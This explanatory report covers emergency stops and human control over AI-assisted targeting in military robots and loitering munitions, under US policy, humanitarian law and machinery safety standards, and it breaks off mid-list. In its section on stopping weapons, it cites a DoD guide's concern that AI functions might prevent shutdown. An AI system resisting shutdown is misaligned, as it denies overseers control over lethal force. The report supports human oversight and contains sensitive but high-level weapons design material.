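# Emergency Stops and Human Control over AI-Assisted Targeting in Military Robots

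## From detecting a target to firing: who decides, and under what law

AI-assisted targeting uses software to help find, choose and hit targets in war. Armed ground robots use it, as do loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until a target appears, then dive into it) and some computerised gunsights. How much of the work people still do varies widely. With some weapons, a soldier watches a video feed and operates the gun by remote control. Others, once switched on, find and attack a target with no further human action. These are called autonomous weapon systems or, in the UN talks in Geneva, lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

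Weapons of this kind predate the current interest in AI, and some contain no AI at all. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to locate enemy radars by their emissions and destroy them since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. Newer weapons can search camera images for targets, so they can attack a much wider range of things. One reported example is the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and strike a target without an operator.

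### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is a single attack on a target, from the first sign of it to the result. Soldiers often call the whole sequence the "kill chain", and different organisations cut it up differently. Seven steps are enough here:

1. Detect: notice that something is there.
2. Identify: work out what it is.
3. Select: single it out as something to attack.
4. Decide: settle whether to attack it now, in these circumstances.
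5. Aim: point the weapon and keep it on the target.
6. Fire.
7. Assess: find out what the shot did, and whether the target needs another.

Most of these steps correspond to functions in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which mentions acquiring, tracking and identifying targets, prioritising them, timing the shot and guiding a munition to its target. The directive has no separate step for deciding whether to fire, but the step is worth keeping because a soldier can select a truck as a target and then hold fire when a bus pulls up beside it.

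Suppose an army posts a tracked robot beside a road to keep enemy vehicles from reaching a bridge. The robot carries a camera, a thermal sensor and a machine gun, and its crew sits a few kilometres away.

In the remotely operated version, an operator controls the robot's gun from a distance. She watches the video, spots a truck, recognises it as an enemy vehicle, selects it as the target, decides to fire, aims and presses the trigger. She then checks the screen to see what happened.

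In the semi-autonomous version, software scans the road for the operator, draws a box around the truck and labels it a military vehicle. The operator looks at the box and decides whether to select the truck. If she does, the software can follow the truck, keep the gun aimed at it and choose when to fire.

With the autonomous version, people do their work earlier. A commander sets the stretch of road, the hours of operation and the kinds of vehicle to attack, and an operator switches the robot on. When a truck that fits the description comes round the bend, the robot fires, even if no person has seen the truck. The Turkish news site Anews explained in a November 2026 report on the Geneva talks that the person operating such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

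| Step | Remotely operated | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person, through the camera | Software | Software |
| Identify | Person | Software proposes, person checks | Software |
| Select | Person | Person | Software |
| Decide | Person | Person | Software, within limits a commander set earlier |
| Aim | Person | Software | Software |
| Fire | Person | Person, or software once the person has selected the target | Software |
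| Assess | Person | Person, with help from software | Software, or a person afterwards |

The robot is an invented example, and its autonomous version is a difficult case. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, discusses a similar one, an autonomous ground combat tank, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He argues that such a tank is probably among the hardest weapons to build and test because it could meet so many different situations and targets. Unless AI improves substantially, he expects it to work under heavy human oversight and on a narrow set of missions. His rule of thumb is that autonomy suits a "cleaner" battlefield, such as open sea or sky, better than a cluttered one.

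### The three classes in the US directive

The Department of Defense counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. This class includes operator-supervised weapons, which are designed to let the operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The road robot therefore remains autonomous even when a person watches over it with a finger on a stop button.

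A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The directive defines remote operation only for a "platform", which is a vehicle or craft under the active control of an operator who is not on board. By extension, a remotely operated weapon is one that a person aims and fires from a distance.

Step 3 therefore determines whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may do nearly everything else, including timing the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target. This makes the class very broad. It includes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. When using one of these, the operator relies on procedure to make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in view when its seeker switches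 on.

The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example of a "specific target group" and expressly rules out a general class or type, such as a model of tank. An operator who tells the road robot to attack the three trucks now parked at the bend has selected a group. If the operator instead tells it to attack any truck, the robot is working as an autonomous weapon, because the operator has not selected a specific group. This answers one doubt that Just Security raises, about whether a category as wide as "any armored vehicle" might qualify. A harder case in the same article remains open. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks in the area, it is doubtful that anyone selected those targets in the sense the definition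 requires.

These definitions may be due for replacement. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for a new review every year. It is unclear from public sources whether the department has issued the update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a larger change, treating the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. With the robot, for example, if software at headquarters finds and ranks the trucks and the operator merely accepts the top of the list, the gun is still semi-autonomous by definition, although software has shaped most of the choice. Such software is an AI decision-support system, but the directive's three classes describe weapons and were not made to cover it.

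### One weapon, more than one class

A weapon can change class without any change to its hardware. The Phalanx, a large rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, is normally under direct human control. Horowitz explains that when more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can track, the operator can turn on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. The road robot could have a similar switch, with one setting that waits for the operator to select a truck and another that does not. In its own review process, the Pentagon treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

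Sometimes a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only because of orders and operating procedures. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in a swarm, and could plausibly operate as autonomous weapons. Anduril has marketed them as having a supervising operator, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in use.

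It is hard for outsiders to establish which class a weapon belongs to. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions in full. The two sides disagree about how the drone was used in Libya. Losing the data link does not prove that a drone chose its own target, because it may be attacking one that its operator chose earlier. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators picked the target groups on their screens and the drones could continue after losing the signal.

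### The law that applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and includes the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. It applies to attacks with any kind of weapon. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

The rule of **distinction** requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. The road robot may fire at an army truck full of soldiers but not at the farmer's truck behind it.

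The **proportionality** rule prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Destroying one lightly loaded supply truck would not justify killing the passengers of a crowded bus next to it.

The law on precautions in attack requires those who plan or carry out an attack to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians, and they must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. For example, a robot's operator might zoom in on a truck's markings to check that it is a military vehicle, then wait for a nearby bus to get clear before firing.

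Distinction and proportionality place different demands on software. Distinction depends partly on recognition, and a well-tested program may recognise an army truck reliably, but recognising a combatant is harder. Horowitz, who favours wider use of autonomous weapons, concedes that it is easier to imagine proving their accuracy against ships and aircraft than trusting them to judge whether a person is a combatant. Proportionality requires weighing military gain against civilian lives, and the gain depends on facts that no camera on the road can supply, such as whether the bridge still matters to the battle that afternoon.

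In the autonomous version, a commander has to do this weighing before the robot is switched on, for vehicles nobody has yet seen. How well this can work depends on how predictable the limits on area, time and target type make the robot's encounters. An hour on a road closed to civilians is more predictable than a week on an open road. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, has warned that the difficulty of predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons makes it harder to comply with that law, especially the rules protecting civilians.

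No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, but none on autonomy. Its Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, extended the expert talks through 2028 without deciding whether their result should be legally binding.

### Approving an attack and stopping one

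In public debate about these weapons, people often treat two independent questions as one. The first is whether a person must approve an attack before it starts, and the second is whether a person must be able to stop it afterwards.

The operator of the remotely operated robot both approves each attack and can stop it, because the gun fires only while she holds the trigger. A soldier who launches a fire-and-forget missile at a chosen tank has approved the attack but may be unable to call the missile back. With the supervised version of the autonomous robot, nobody approves the attack on a given truck, but the operator can break it off. With some weapons, nobody can either approve the specific target or stop the attack. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that a pilot fires where communications are down. The missile turns on its seeker, finds a target by computer vision and destroys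 it, and nobody can stop it after launch.

Horowitz would object to the claim that nobody approved that last attack. A commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile, and he considers those decisions the human judgment that counts, as with today's radar-guided missiles. The disagreement is over what a person has to approve. Someone approved the mission in all these cases, but most demands for human approval are about approving the particular target, which nobody does in the autonomous cases.

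Approving and stopping an attack also differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is distracted or the radio link has failed. A robot that needs her approval does not fire, and the likely result is that it misses an enemy truck. But a robot that fires unless she stops it will act on a software mistake if she doesn't notice the mistake in time. A right to stop is therefore a weaker safeguard against wrongful attacks than a duty to approve, though it lets the weapon act much faster.

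The difference is usually described as having a human "in the loop", who must approve, or "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Officials do not use these terms consistently. A Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Horowitz calls this a myth, and the directive's wording supports him. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each target.

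US policy has recently paid more attention to humans' ability to stop AI systems. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would then go from approving actions to being able to stop them, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A US Senate committee finished drafting a defence bill with a similar emphasis in June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would specify that "human judgment" includes supervision by operators and methods for intervention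 or termination, but does not list approval of each target among the requirements.

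## What an emergency stop is, and what it does to a weapon

A person who supervises an autonomous weapon needs a way to stop it. Designers of industrial machines have long dealt with a similar need, and engineers who test military robots use the same term, "emergency stop", and many of the same design rules. The comparison works well for a robot driving across a test range but less well for a weapon in combat, because a factory press is harmless once it stops moving, while many weapons are still dangerous.

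### Emergency stops on industrial machines

The main standard on emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines an emergency stop as a function that a person starts with a single action to avert or reduce a danger to people, the machine or the work in progress. The function must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, but it must not disable protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped worker. The machine then stays stopped until someone resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

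ISO also requires machines to be designed so that people can press the emergency stop without first considering the consequences. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller should be able to press the button at once, because the designers have already made sure that stopping creates no new danger. This is the hardest rule in the standard to keep for a weapon. ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, not a substitute for them, and exempts machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk.

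A companion standard, IEC 60204-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* gives a short summary under the standard's European number:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors at once, and the machine runs down uncontrolled.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
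- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on.

A heavy flywheel may coast for a long time after a category 0 stop, so braking it under power can be safer. ISO leaves the choice between categories 0 and 1 to a risk assessment. Category 2 does not qualify as an emergency stop, and *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for any shutdown in the event of danger, presumably because a machine that still has power can move again if its controller malfunctions. Cutting all the power can also be dangerous. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which may have to stay on during the stop to keep the workpiece it holds from flying off.

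### Keeping the stop separate from the controller

If a stop button only sends a request to the computer that runs the machine, a crash of that computer can disable the stop when someone needs it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because one fault disables both the system and its safeguard. They guard against it by giving the stop its own route to the motors or brakes, and sometimes its own power supply.

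The US Army's *Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008) is a test procedure for ground robots ranging from throwable ones to 70-ton vehicles, including armed and autonomous ones. It reports frequent uncontrolled movement in these vehicles, with radio interference, mechanical failures and software design among the causes. The procedure therefore requires a second emergency stop, with its own power supply, to back up the one built into the vehicle. This backup must work without the onboard computers or the operator's control unit, and an observer in another vehicle or elsewhere on the range must be able to trigger it. A fail-safe mechanical device must apply the brakes. In a common design, power holds the brakes off against a spring, so losing power applies them.

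A later procedure, the US Army's *Safe Operation of Mobile Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2010), covers remotely operated vehicles. If a vehicle could injure or kill someone, testers must install an independent shutdown system and check that it works before any other testing or training. They restrain the vehicle, run its wheels or tracks as if it were making a slow, wide turn, trigger the shutdown and record the result. They then repeat the test for every other emergency shutdown method.

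Both documents describe practice on test ranges. Some of the shutdown systems in the 2010 procedure belong to the test centre and are not meant to be part of the finished vehicle, so a robot that had an independent stop during its trials may not have one in combat.

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives programme managers broader but non-binding guidance for weapons in service. It recommends that an operator be able to abort a mission "if appropriate and feasible", through a function separate from the AI software and possibly over its own command path. The stated reason is that the operator may have to override AI functions that would otherwise prevent shutdown. The guide also recommends that firing a weapon take at least two separate messages in the right order, each resulting from a separate action by whoever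 controls the weapon. ISO asks for only one action to stop a machine. It is therefore harder to fire by accident than to stop by accident, which is sensible wherever an unwanted shot would do more harm.

A stop command sent by radio may never arrive, whereas a wired stop button can work by breaking a circuit, so that a severed cable has the same effect as pressing the button. Designers of wireless controls can address this by making the machine run only while it keeps receiving a valid signal and stop when the signal is lost. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017), the standard for wireless machine controls, provides for an automatic stop as well as the emergency stop that an operator triggers. The handset and the machine exchange short messages, each of which can carry an address and an error-detecting code. When the operator is not commanding anything, the handset can send neutral messages,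 which cause no dangerous movement but maintain the link and so prevent an automatic stop. They also help prevent a sudden movement when contact returns after a gap. A draft second edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds a section on cybersecurity. National committees could vote on it until February 2026, and it may still change.

This logic also stops the machine when the only fault is a lost radio signal. A factory loses a few minutes of work. An army whose weapons followed the same rule would lose the use of them whenever the enemy jammed its radios, so it cannot simply copy the factory's rule.

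### The stops a weapon can have

The Defense Department's guide uses "abort" for almost any way of interrupting an unmanned system, whether it is driving, firing or learning. More exact terms are useful because different stops act on different parts of a weapon.

Cutting drive power is the kind of stop most similar to a factory emergency stop. It stops the tracks of the road robot in the earlier example, but the gun can keep firing from where the robot stopped unless the designers connected it to the same control.

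Hold fire is a command that stops a weapon from shooting while its sensors and movement continue. The robot's camera can still follow the truck, so the operator can take a second look and resume if the target proves lawful. This resembles a category 2 stop and has the same weakness, because the weapon still has power and a software fault could start it firing again. A cautious design would let the operator hold fire in doubtful cases and give her a separate control that cuts power to the firing circuit.

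An abort, in the narrow sense, diverts or disarms a munition already on its way to a target. This saves the target, but a disarmed drone will still come down somewhere, and its weight, speed and any remaining fuel can do damage there.

Recall brings a weapon back to where its crew can recover it. Everything it needs to fly or drive has to keep working, and its warhead may still be armed when the weapon arrives. The guide lists the return of an unsafe system to base as a safety concern, and advises crews to treat any unmanned system as unsafe until they have verified its state.

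Self-neutralisation destroys or disables a weapon without a human command, for instance after a set time. A 30-minute limit prevents a loitering munition from remaining a danger for days, but it does not correct a mistaken attack within those 30 minutes. The guide recommends that self-destruction leave no unexploded ordnance, and gives the example of a design that alerts the operator beforehand.

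Lost-link behaviour is what a remotely operated system is set to do when it loses contact with its operator. According to the guide, if contact is unexpectedly lost for longer than a set time, the system should enter a safe state and the control unit should notify the operator immediately. The system also needs to distinguish such a loss from radio silence the crew planned. One ground vehicle in the guide's examples lost its signal and drove itself to a preset exit point at reduced speed. An aircraft with no return point in its software would fly on out of range.

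The guide gives a harder example, in which an aircraft receives an order to fire just before the link fails. If contact returns, the guide says, the aircraft and its weapons should go to the planned or expected state. It also suggests considering a period of validity for commands that affect safety. An order to fire at a truck may be correct when given but disastrous ten minutes later, when a bus has stopped beside it, so an order that expires is safer than one that remains valid until the radio recovers.

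| Stop | What it halts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting drive power | The vehicle's movement | Sensors, radio and, unless the stop covers it, the gun |
| Hold fire | Further shots | Movement, sensors and aiming; rounds already in the air |
| Abort | The attack on the current target | The munition's flight, until it comes down elsewhere |
| Recall | The mission | Propulsion, navigation and perhaps an armed warhead |
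| Self-neutralisation | The weapon, permanently | Everything, until the set time or condition |
| Lost-link behaviour | Whatever its settings specify, possibly nothing | Whatever its settings specify, possibly the attack |

Only some of these let a person intervene at the moment of danger. An operator has to send the command to hold fire, abort or recall, and a distant weapon can receive it only over a working link. Self-neutralisation and lost-link behaviour need no link, but somebody decides on them earlier, without knowing the situation in which they will take effect.

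A stop also needs a defined reach, which ISO calls its "span of control." ISO requires the stop to cover the whole machine by default, but allows exceptions where stopping linked machines together would create new hazards. For groups such as drone swarms, the guide recommends a way to individually abort any member that fails to act on a stop meant for the whole group.

### The safe-state problem

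A safe state is the condition a system enters when stopped, chosen because it does the least harm. For most factory machines, this means standing still without power. No single state is safe for a weapon in every situation, and the guide defines a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable for what the system is doing and where. By that definition, a loaded, armed weapon is unsafe in a warehouse or on a transport ship but safe while it engages a target, "except to the enemy".

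A ground robot is easy to stop safely because it can halt. Its brakes must hold on a slope and its gun must stop too, but a stationary robot with a disabled gun endangers few people. It may block the road or be captured, and the army will usually accept those losses to prevent a wrongful attack. But even a simple vehicle can have a badly chosen safe state. The guide describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat entered its preset safe state, spinning in circles until it ran out of fuel. The guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

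A munition in flight cannot halt. If an operator cuts the motor of a winged drone above a town, it glides or falls into the town, so a category 0 stop amounts to an uncontrolled crash. The better choices are to steer it to empty ground, send it back to circling, disarm it or destroy it in the air. Each needs something that may be missing at the time, such as fuel, height, a working link or an empty field within reach. Planners therefore have to prepare some options before launch. Because some targets lie beyond the point from which a system can return, the guide recommends marking other places along the route where it can land, destroy itself or become permanently inert. The operator should also be able to change those places during the mission.

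Stopping a defensive gun may lead to deaths. Suppose a ship's gun is shooting at incoming missiles in automatic mode, as the Phalanx can. If the operator shuts it down, the next missile may hit the crew. But if the gun has begun to track a friendly helicopter, letting it continue may kill the people on board. No single state of the gun is safe in both situations, so someone has to judge which one the ship is in. An emergency stop on such a gun therefore doesn't meet the ISO rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button.

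This is a weak argument for leaving out the stop, but it is a reason to design it more carefully. A hold-fire command that applies to one target or one sector of sky would spare the helicopter while the gun kept defending the ship from other directions. If the operator has to stop the whole gun, the radar can keep tracking so that the crew is unprotected for less time. These measures reduce the conflict but do not remove it, because a missile and a helicopter can approach from the same direction.

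### The time a stop needs

Even a well-designed stop fails if it comes too late. A person has to notice that something is wrong and decide to intervene, after which the command has to reach the weapon and take effect. A stop prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to take effect < time left before harm.

Time is measured from when the operator can first see a sign of the error. The last term on the left includes the whole manoeuvre, because a munition that has started to turn has not been stopped while it is still close enough to hurt people.

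The figures in this example are illustrative and don't describe a real weapon. A loitering munition dives towards a truck at 50 metres per second. When it is 600 metres from impact, the picture becomes clear enough to show that the truck is an ambulance, which leaves the operator 600 ÷ 50 = 12 seconds. She takes 5 seconds to notice and 3 to decide. Transmission takes 1 second and diverting the munition takes 2, for a total of 11, so the abort succeeds with one second to spare.

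If the picture becomes clear only at 400 metres, 8 seconds are left and the same abort comes 3 seconds too late. With these reaction times, the error has to be visible before the munition comes within 550 metres of the target (11 seconds × 50 metres per second). Doubling the speed would double that distance to 1,100 metres.

In the 400-metre case, the abort would come too late even if the radio and the steering worked instantly, because the operator needs all 8 available seconds to notice the error and decide. To save the ambulance, the designers would have to show her the error sooner, help her recognise it faster, slow the munition down, or make it circle until she has had a proper look. Circling risks losing a target that moves away.

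Guns are different because the harm begins with the first round. Suppose a gun fires 75 rounds a second, again an illustrative figure, and needs two seconds to fall silent after the operator presses the stop button. It will fire another 150 rounds after she presses it. If she also needs 8 seconds to notice and decide, as in the munition example, the gun will already have fired 600 rounds when she presses it. A stop control can cut a burst short, but to prevent the harm entirely, the operator must act before the first shot, while the gun is still turning towards the wrong target. She has only the interval between the gun's choice of target and its first round, which fast defensive systems are designed to keep short.

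### Having a stop and being able to stop

A specification can state truthfully that a weapon has an abort function, although the function may fail on many of the occasions when someone needs it. A simple calculation shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that a weapon starts a wrongful attack, and consider three conditions for stopping it, with probabilities that are again illustrative:

- The link is up: 0.9.
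- The operator notices the error, given that the link is up: 0.7.
- She acts in time, given that the link is up and she has noticed: 0.8.

The chance that all three conditions hold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. Out of 100 wrongful attacks, the link would be up in 90, and the operator would notice the error in 63 of those and stop about 50. The other 50 or so would go ahead, even though each condition looks fairly reliable by itself.

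By the same arithmetic, improving noticing would help most, because it is the weakest of the three. Perfect noticing would raise the result from 0.50 to 0.72, compared with 0.63 if every response were timely and 0.56 if the link were perfect. Noticing is also the hardest to guarantee by engineering, since it depends on how well people supervise automatic systems.

The second and third probabilities in the list must be conditional because battle conditions link them. Heavy fighting can disturb the radio, distract the operator and shorten the time available, all at once. Measuring each factor separately on a quiet range and multiplying the results would probably give too high a figure for combat. The calculation also assumes that the stop mechanism always works and that the weapon has a safe state to go to. If the mechanism worked only 95 times in 100, the result would fall to 0.48.

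Lost-link behaviour changes the outcome in the 10 attacks out of 100 in which the link is down. If the weapon continues its attack without contact, all 10 go ahead. If it breaks off as soon as contact fails, and has time to do so, those 10 stop as well, and the total number stopped rises from about 50 to about 60. But the weapon would break off whether or not the attack was lawful, so on the same figures it would also abandon one lawful attack in ten. A military can accept that loss more easily for a munition searching for trucks than for a gun protecting a ship from missiles.

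## Existing rules that require a way to stop a weapon

No treaty in force requires weapons in general to have a control that lets a person stop them. The closest binding rules require mines and torpedoes to disarm themselves. The ability to disengage or deactivate a weapon appears mostly in policies that governments and alliances wrote for their own forces and can change. Negotiators in Geneva have worked on a clause about deactivating autonomous weapons, but after the November Review Conference, Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) noted that any resulting rules could still be optional.

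### Mines and torpedoes

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 deals with contact mines at sea. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 both navies had laid mines off the Chinese coast. Some broke loose, and they went on killing fishermen and merchant sailors after the war. The convention forbids the use of:

- drifting contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them;
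- moored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose;
- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark.

All of these are early forms of self-neutralisation. The rule for drifting mines also resembles a lost-link rule, because the hour starts when human control ends. But the rule does not require anyone to be able to disarm the mine during that hour, when it may still sink any ship that touches it.

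The convention binds only its parties, and its text limits it to wars in which every belligerent is a party. Its wording does not cover later mines that react to a ship's magnetism or noise, although the US Navy's legal handbook treats the convention's principles as a guide for modern mines. The convention sets no standard for how reliably the mechanism must work.

Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which states adopted in 1996, sets numerical limits on failures in anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Under its technical annex, no more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that makes it inert, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

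If an army scatters 1,000 of these mines, up to 100 may remain after 30 days, and at most one may still work after 120 days. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up must disable at least 99 of the remaining 100. The back-up's failure rate therefore has to be measured among mines whose self-destruct mechanism has already failed. If damp or a hard landing tends to ruin both mechanisms together, testing each one separately and multiplying their failure rates would make the mines look safer than they are.

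The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor to keep civilians out. The protocol therefore accepts human supervision as an alternative to the mechanism, although the guards' job is to keep civilians out and they need no means of switching the mines off. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and specifies no failure rate.

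The protocol's parties include the United States, Russia and China, and it applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. Parties to the 1997 Ottawa Convention have gone further and given up anti-personnel mines.

A later treaty applies similar requirements to weapons that search for their own targets. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most munitions that release smaller bombs, but it exempts some that carry fewer than ten. To qualify, each smaller bomb must weigh more than four kilograms and be designed to detect and engage a single target. It must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates the bomb if that mechanism fails. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the convention.

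None of these treaties covers the road robot from the earlier examples. Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground that explodes when a person or vehicle approaches or touches it, which describes neither a robot with a machine gun nor a loitering munition. The drafters of a new rule could still borrow the method of setting requirements that can be tested. Testers can check whether a weapon meets a time limit, stays under a maximum failure rate and has a back-up, but it is much harder to check whether it meets a standard like "appropriate levels of human judgment".

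### The duty to call off an attack

Humanitarian law gives people a general duty to stop certain attacks, but it does not prescribe equipment for doing so. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC's study of customary law contains a similar rule that each party to a conflict must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack. This rule matters for states outside the protocol, such as the United States.

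What the rule requires depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". If the robot has a hold-fire command and its operator sees a bus pull up beside the truck, she must use the command. If the army bought a robot without one, she cannot stop the attack, and it is doubtful that she has broken the rule. The army arguably failed to take precautions when it bought or deployed such a robot, but the rule on cancelling attacks does not settle whether it did.

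### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, contains more about stopping them than the treaties do, though people sometimes overstate its contents. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary in June that the procedures under the directive ensure that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "allow for termination". Several passages of the directive bear on termination, but none requires an emergency stop as such.

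The Department of Defense directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that shows the system's status, and that provides "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". It does not specify which functions the operator must be able to deactivate, how fast, or whether this must be possible during an attack. An off switch that the crew can use only before launch would arguably be enough. The stop also does not need its own circuit or command path, unlike the backup stop in the US Army's test procedures for ground robots.

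Another passage requires testing, training and procedures to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time, area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose the commander has allowed the road robot to fire between six and seven in the morning on a two-kilometre stretch. A truck appears at one minute to seven, and the robot needs two minutes to get a clear shot. Its permission will expire before then, so it has to break off or ask the operator. If the enemy has jammed its radio, it has to break off.

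The weapon carries out this duty to stop, and no person needs to be involved. The duty also helps only when the weapon can detect that it is about to exceed a limit. If the robot mistakes a bus for an army truck at half past six, on the permitted stretch, its software detects no breach of the limits and does not trigger the termination.

The original version of the directive, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, limited engagements only in time. The 2023 version added limits on area and other constraints. However, it requires only sufficient confidence that weapons will behave this way, whereas the 2012 version required measures to "ensure" it. The new standard is probably more realistic about what testing can show, but it is also less strict.

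The 2012 version also had a rule for lost communications, which does not appear in the 2023 text. Designers had to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not select and engage new targets by itself if its link failed or deteriorated. The rule did not require the weapon to stop attacking a target that its operator had selected before the link failed.

The definitions in the 2023 directive preserve much of the old rule. If the road robot's makers intend it to choose its own targets when the radio fails, it has an autonomous mode, and the department will treat the whole weapon as autonomous. But a robot that starts choosing targets because of a software fault has no intended autonomous mode, and the directive has no specific design rule against that behaviour. It relies instead on a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and it lists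 jamming and degraded communications among those failures. The directive adds that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

The wording closest to a stop requirement comes from the department's AI ethics principles, which it adopted in February 2020 and wrote into the directive in 2023. The "governable" principle requires the department to design AI capabilities so that harmful side effects can be noticed and prevented, and to keep "the ability to disengage or deactivate" fielded systems that behave in unintended ways. Unlike the rule on interfaces, this principle clearly covers weapons already in use.

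The principle applies to AI capabilities, so it doesn't cover an autonomous weapon that contains no AI. It also doesn't specify who or what must disengage the system, so a weapon that shuts itself down when it detects a fault could arguably comply without giving anyone a control to press. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body that proposed the principles in 2019, had specified "human or automated" disengagement, but the department left those words out.

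The directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes operator-supervised weapons but is not limited to them. Only the supervised class must, by definition, let a human stop the weapon, so the directive leaves room for autonomous weapons that nobody can stop after activation.

The directive does not require a human in the loop either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (updated 26 March 2026) explains that human judgment over the use of force means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and need not mean manual control of it. The primer quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every context. It also states that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to news reports. Senior officials have not confirmed that the country is developing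 any, but have said it may have to if its competitors do.

### Review, exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before entry into service.

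These officials check many of the points above. Before development, they verify that the design will terminate an engagement or ask for input when it cannot stay within its limits, and that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, they verify that operators have clear procedures to deactivate functions, and that tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The list of checks has no separate item on whether an operator can break off an attack in progress.

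The following weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
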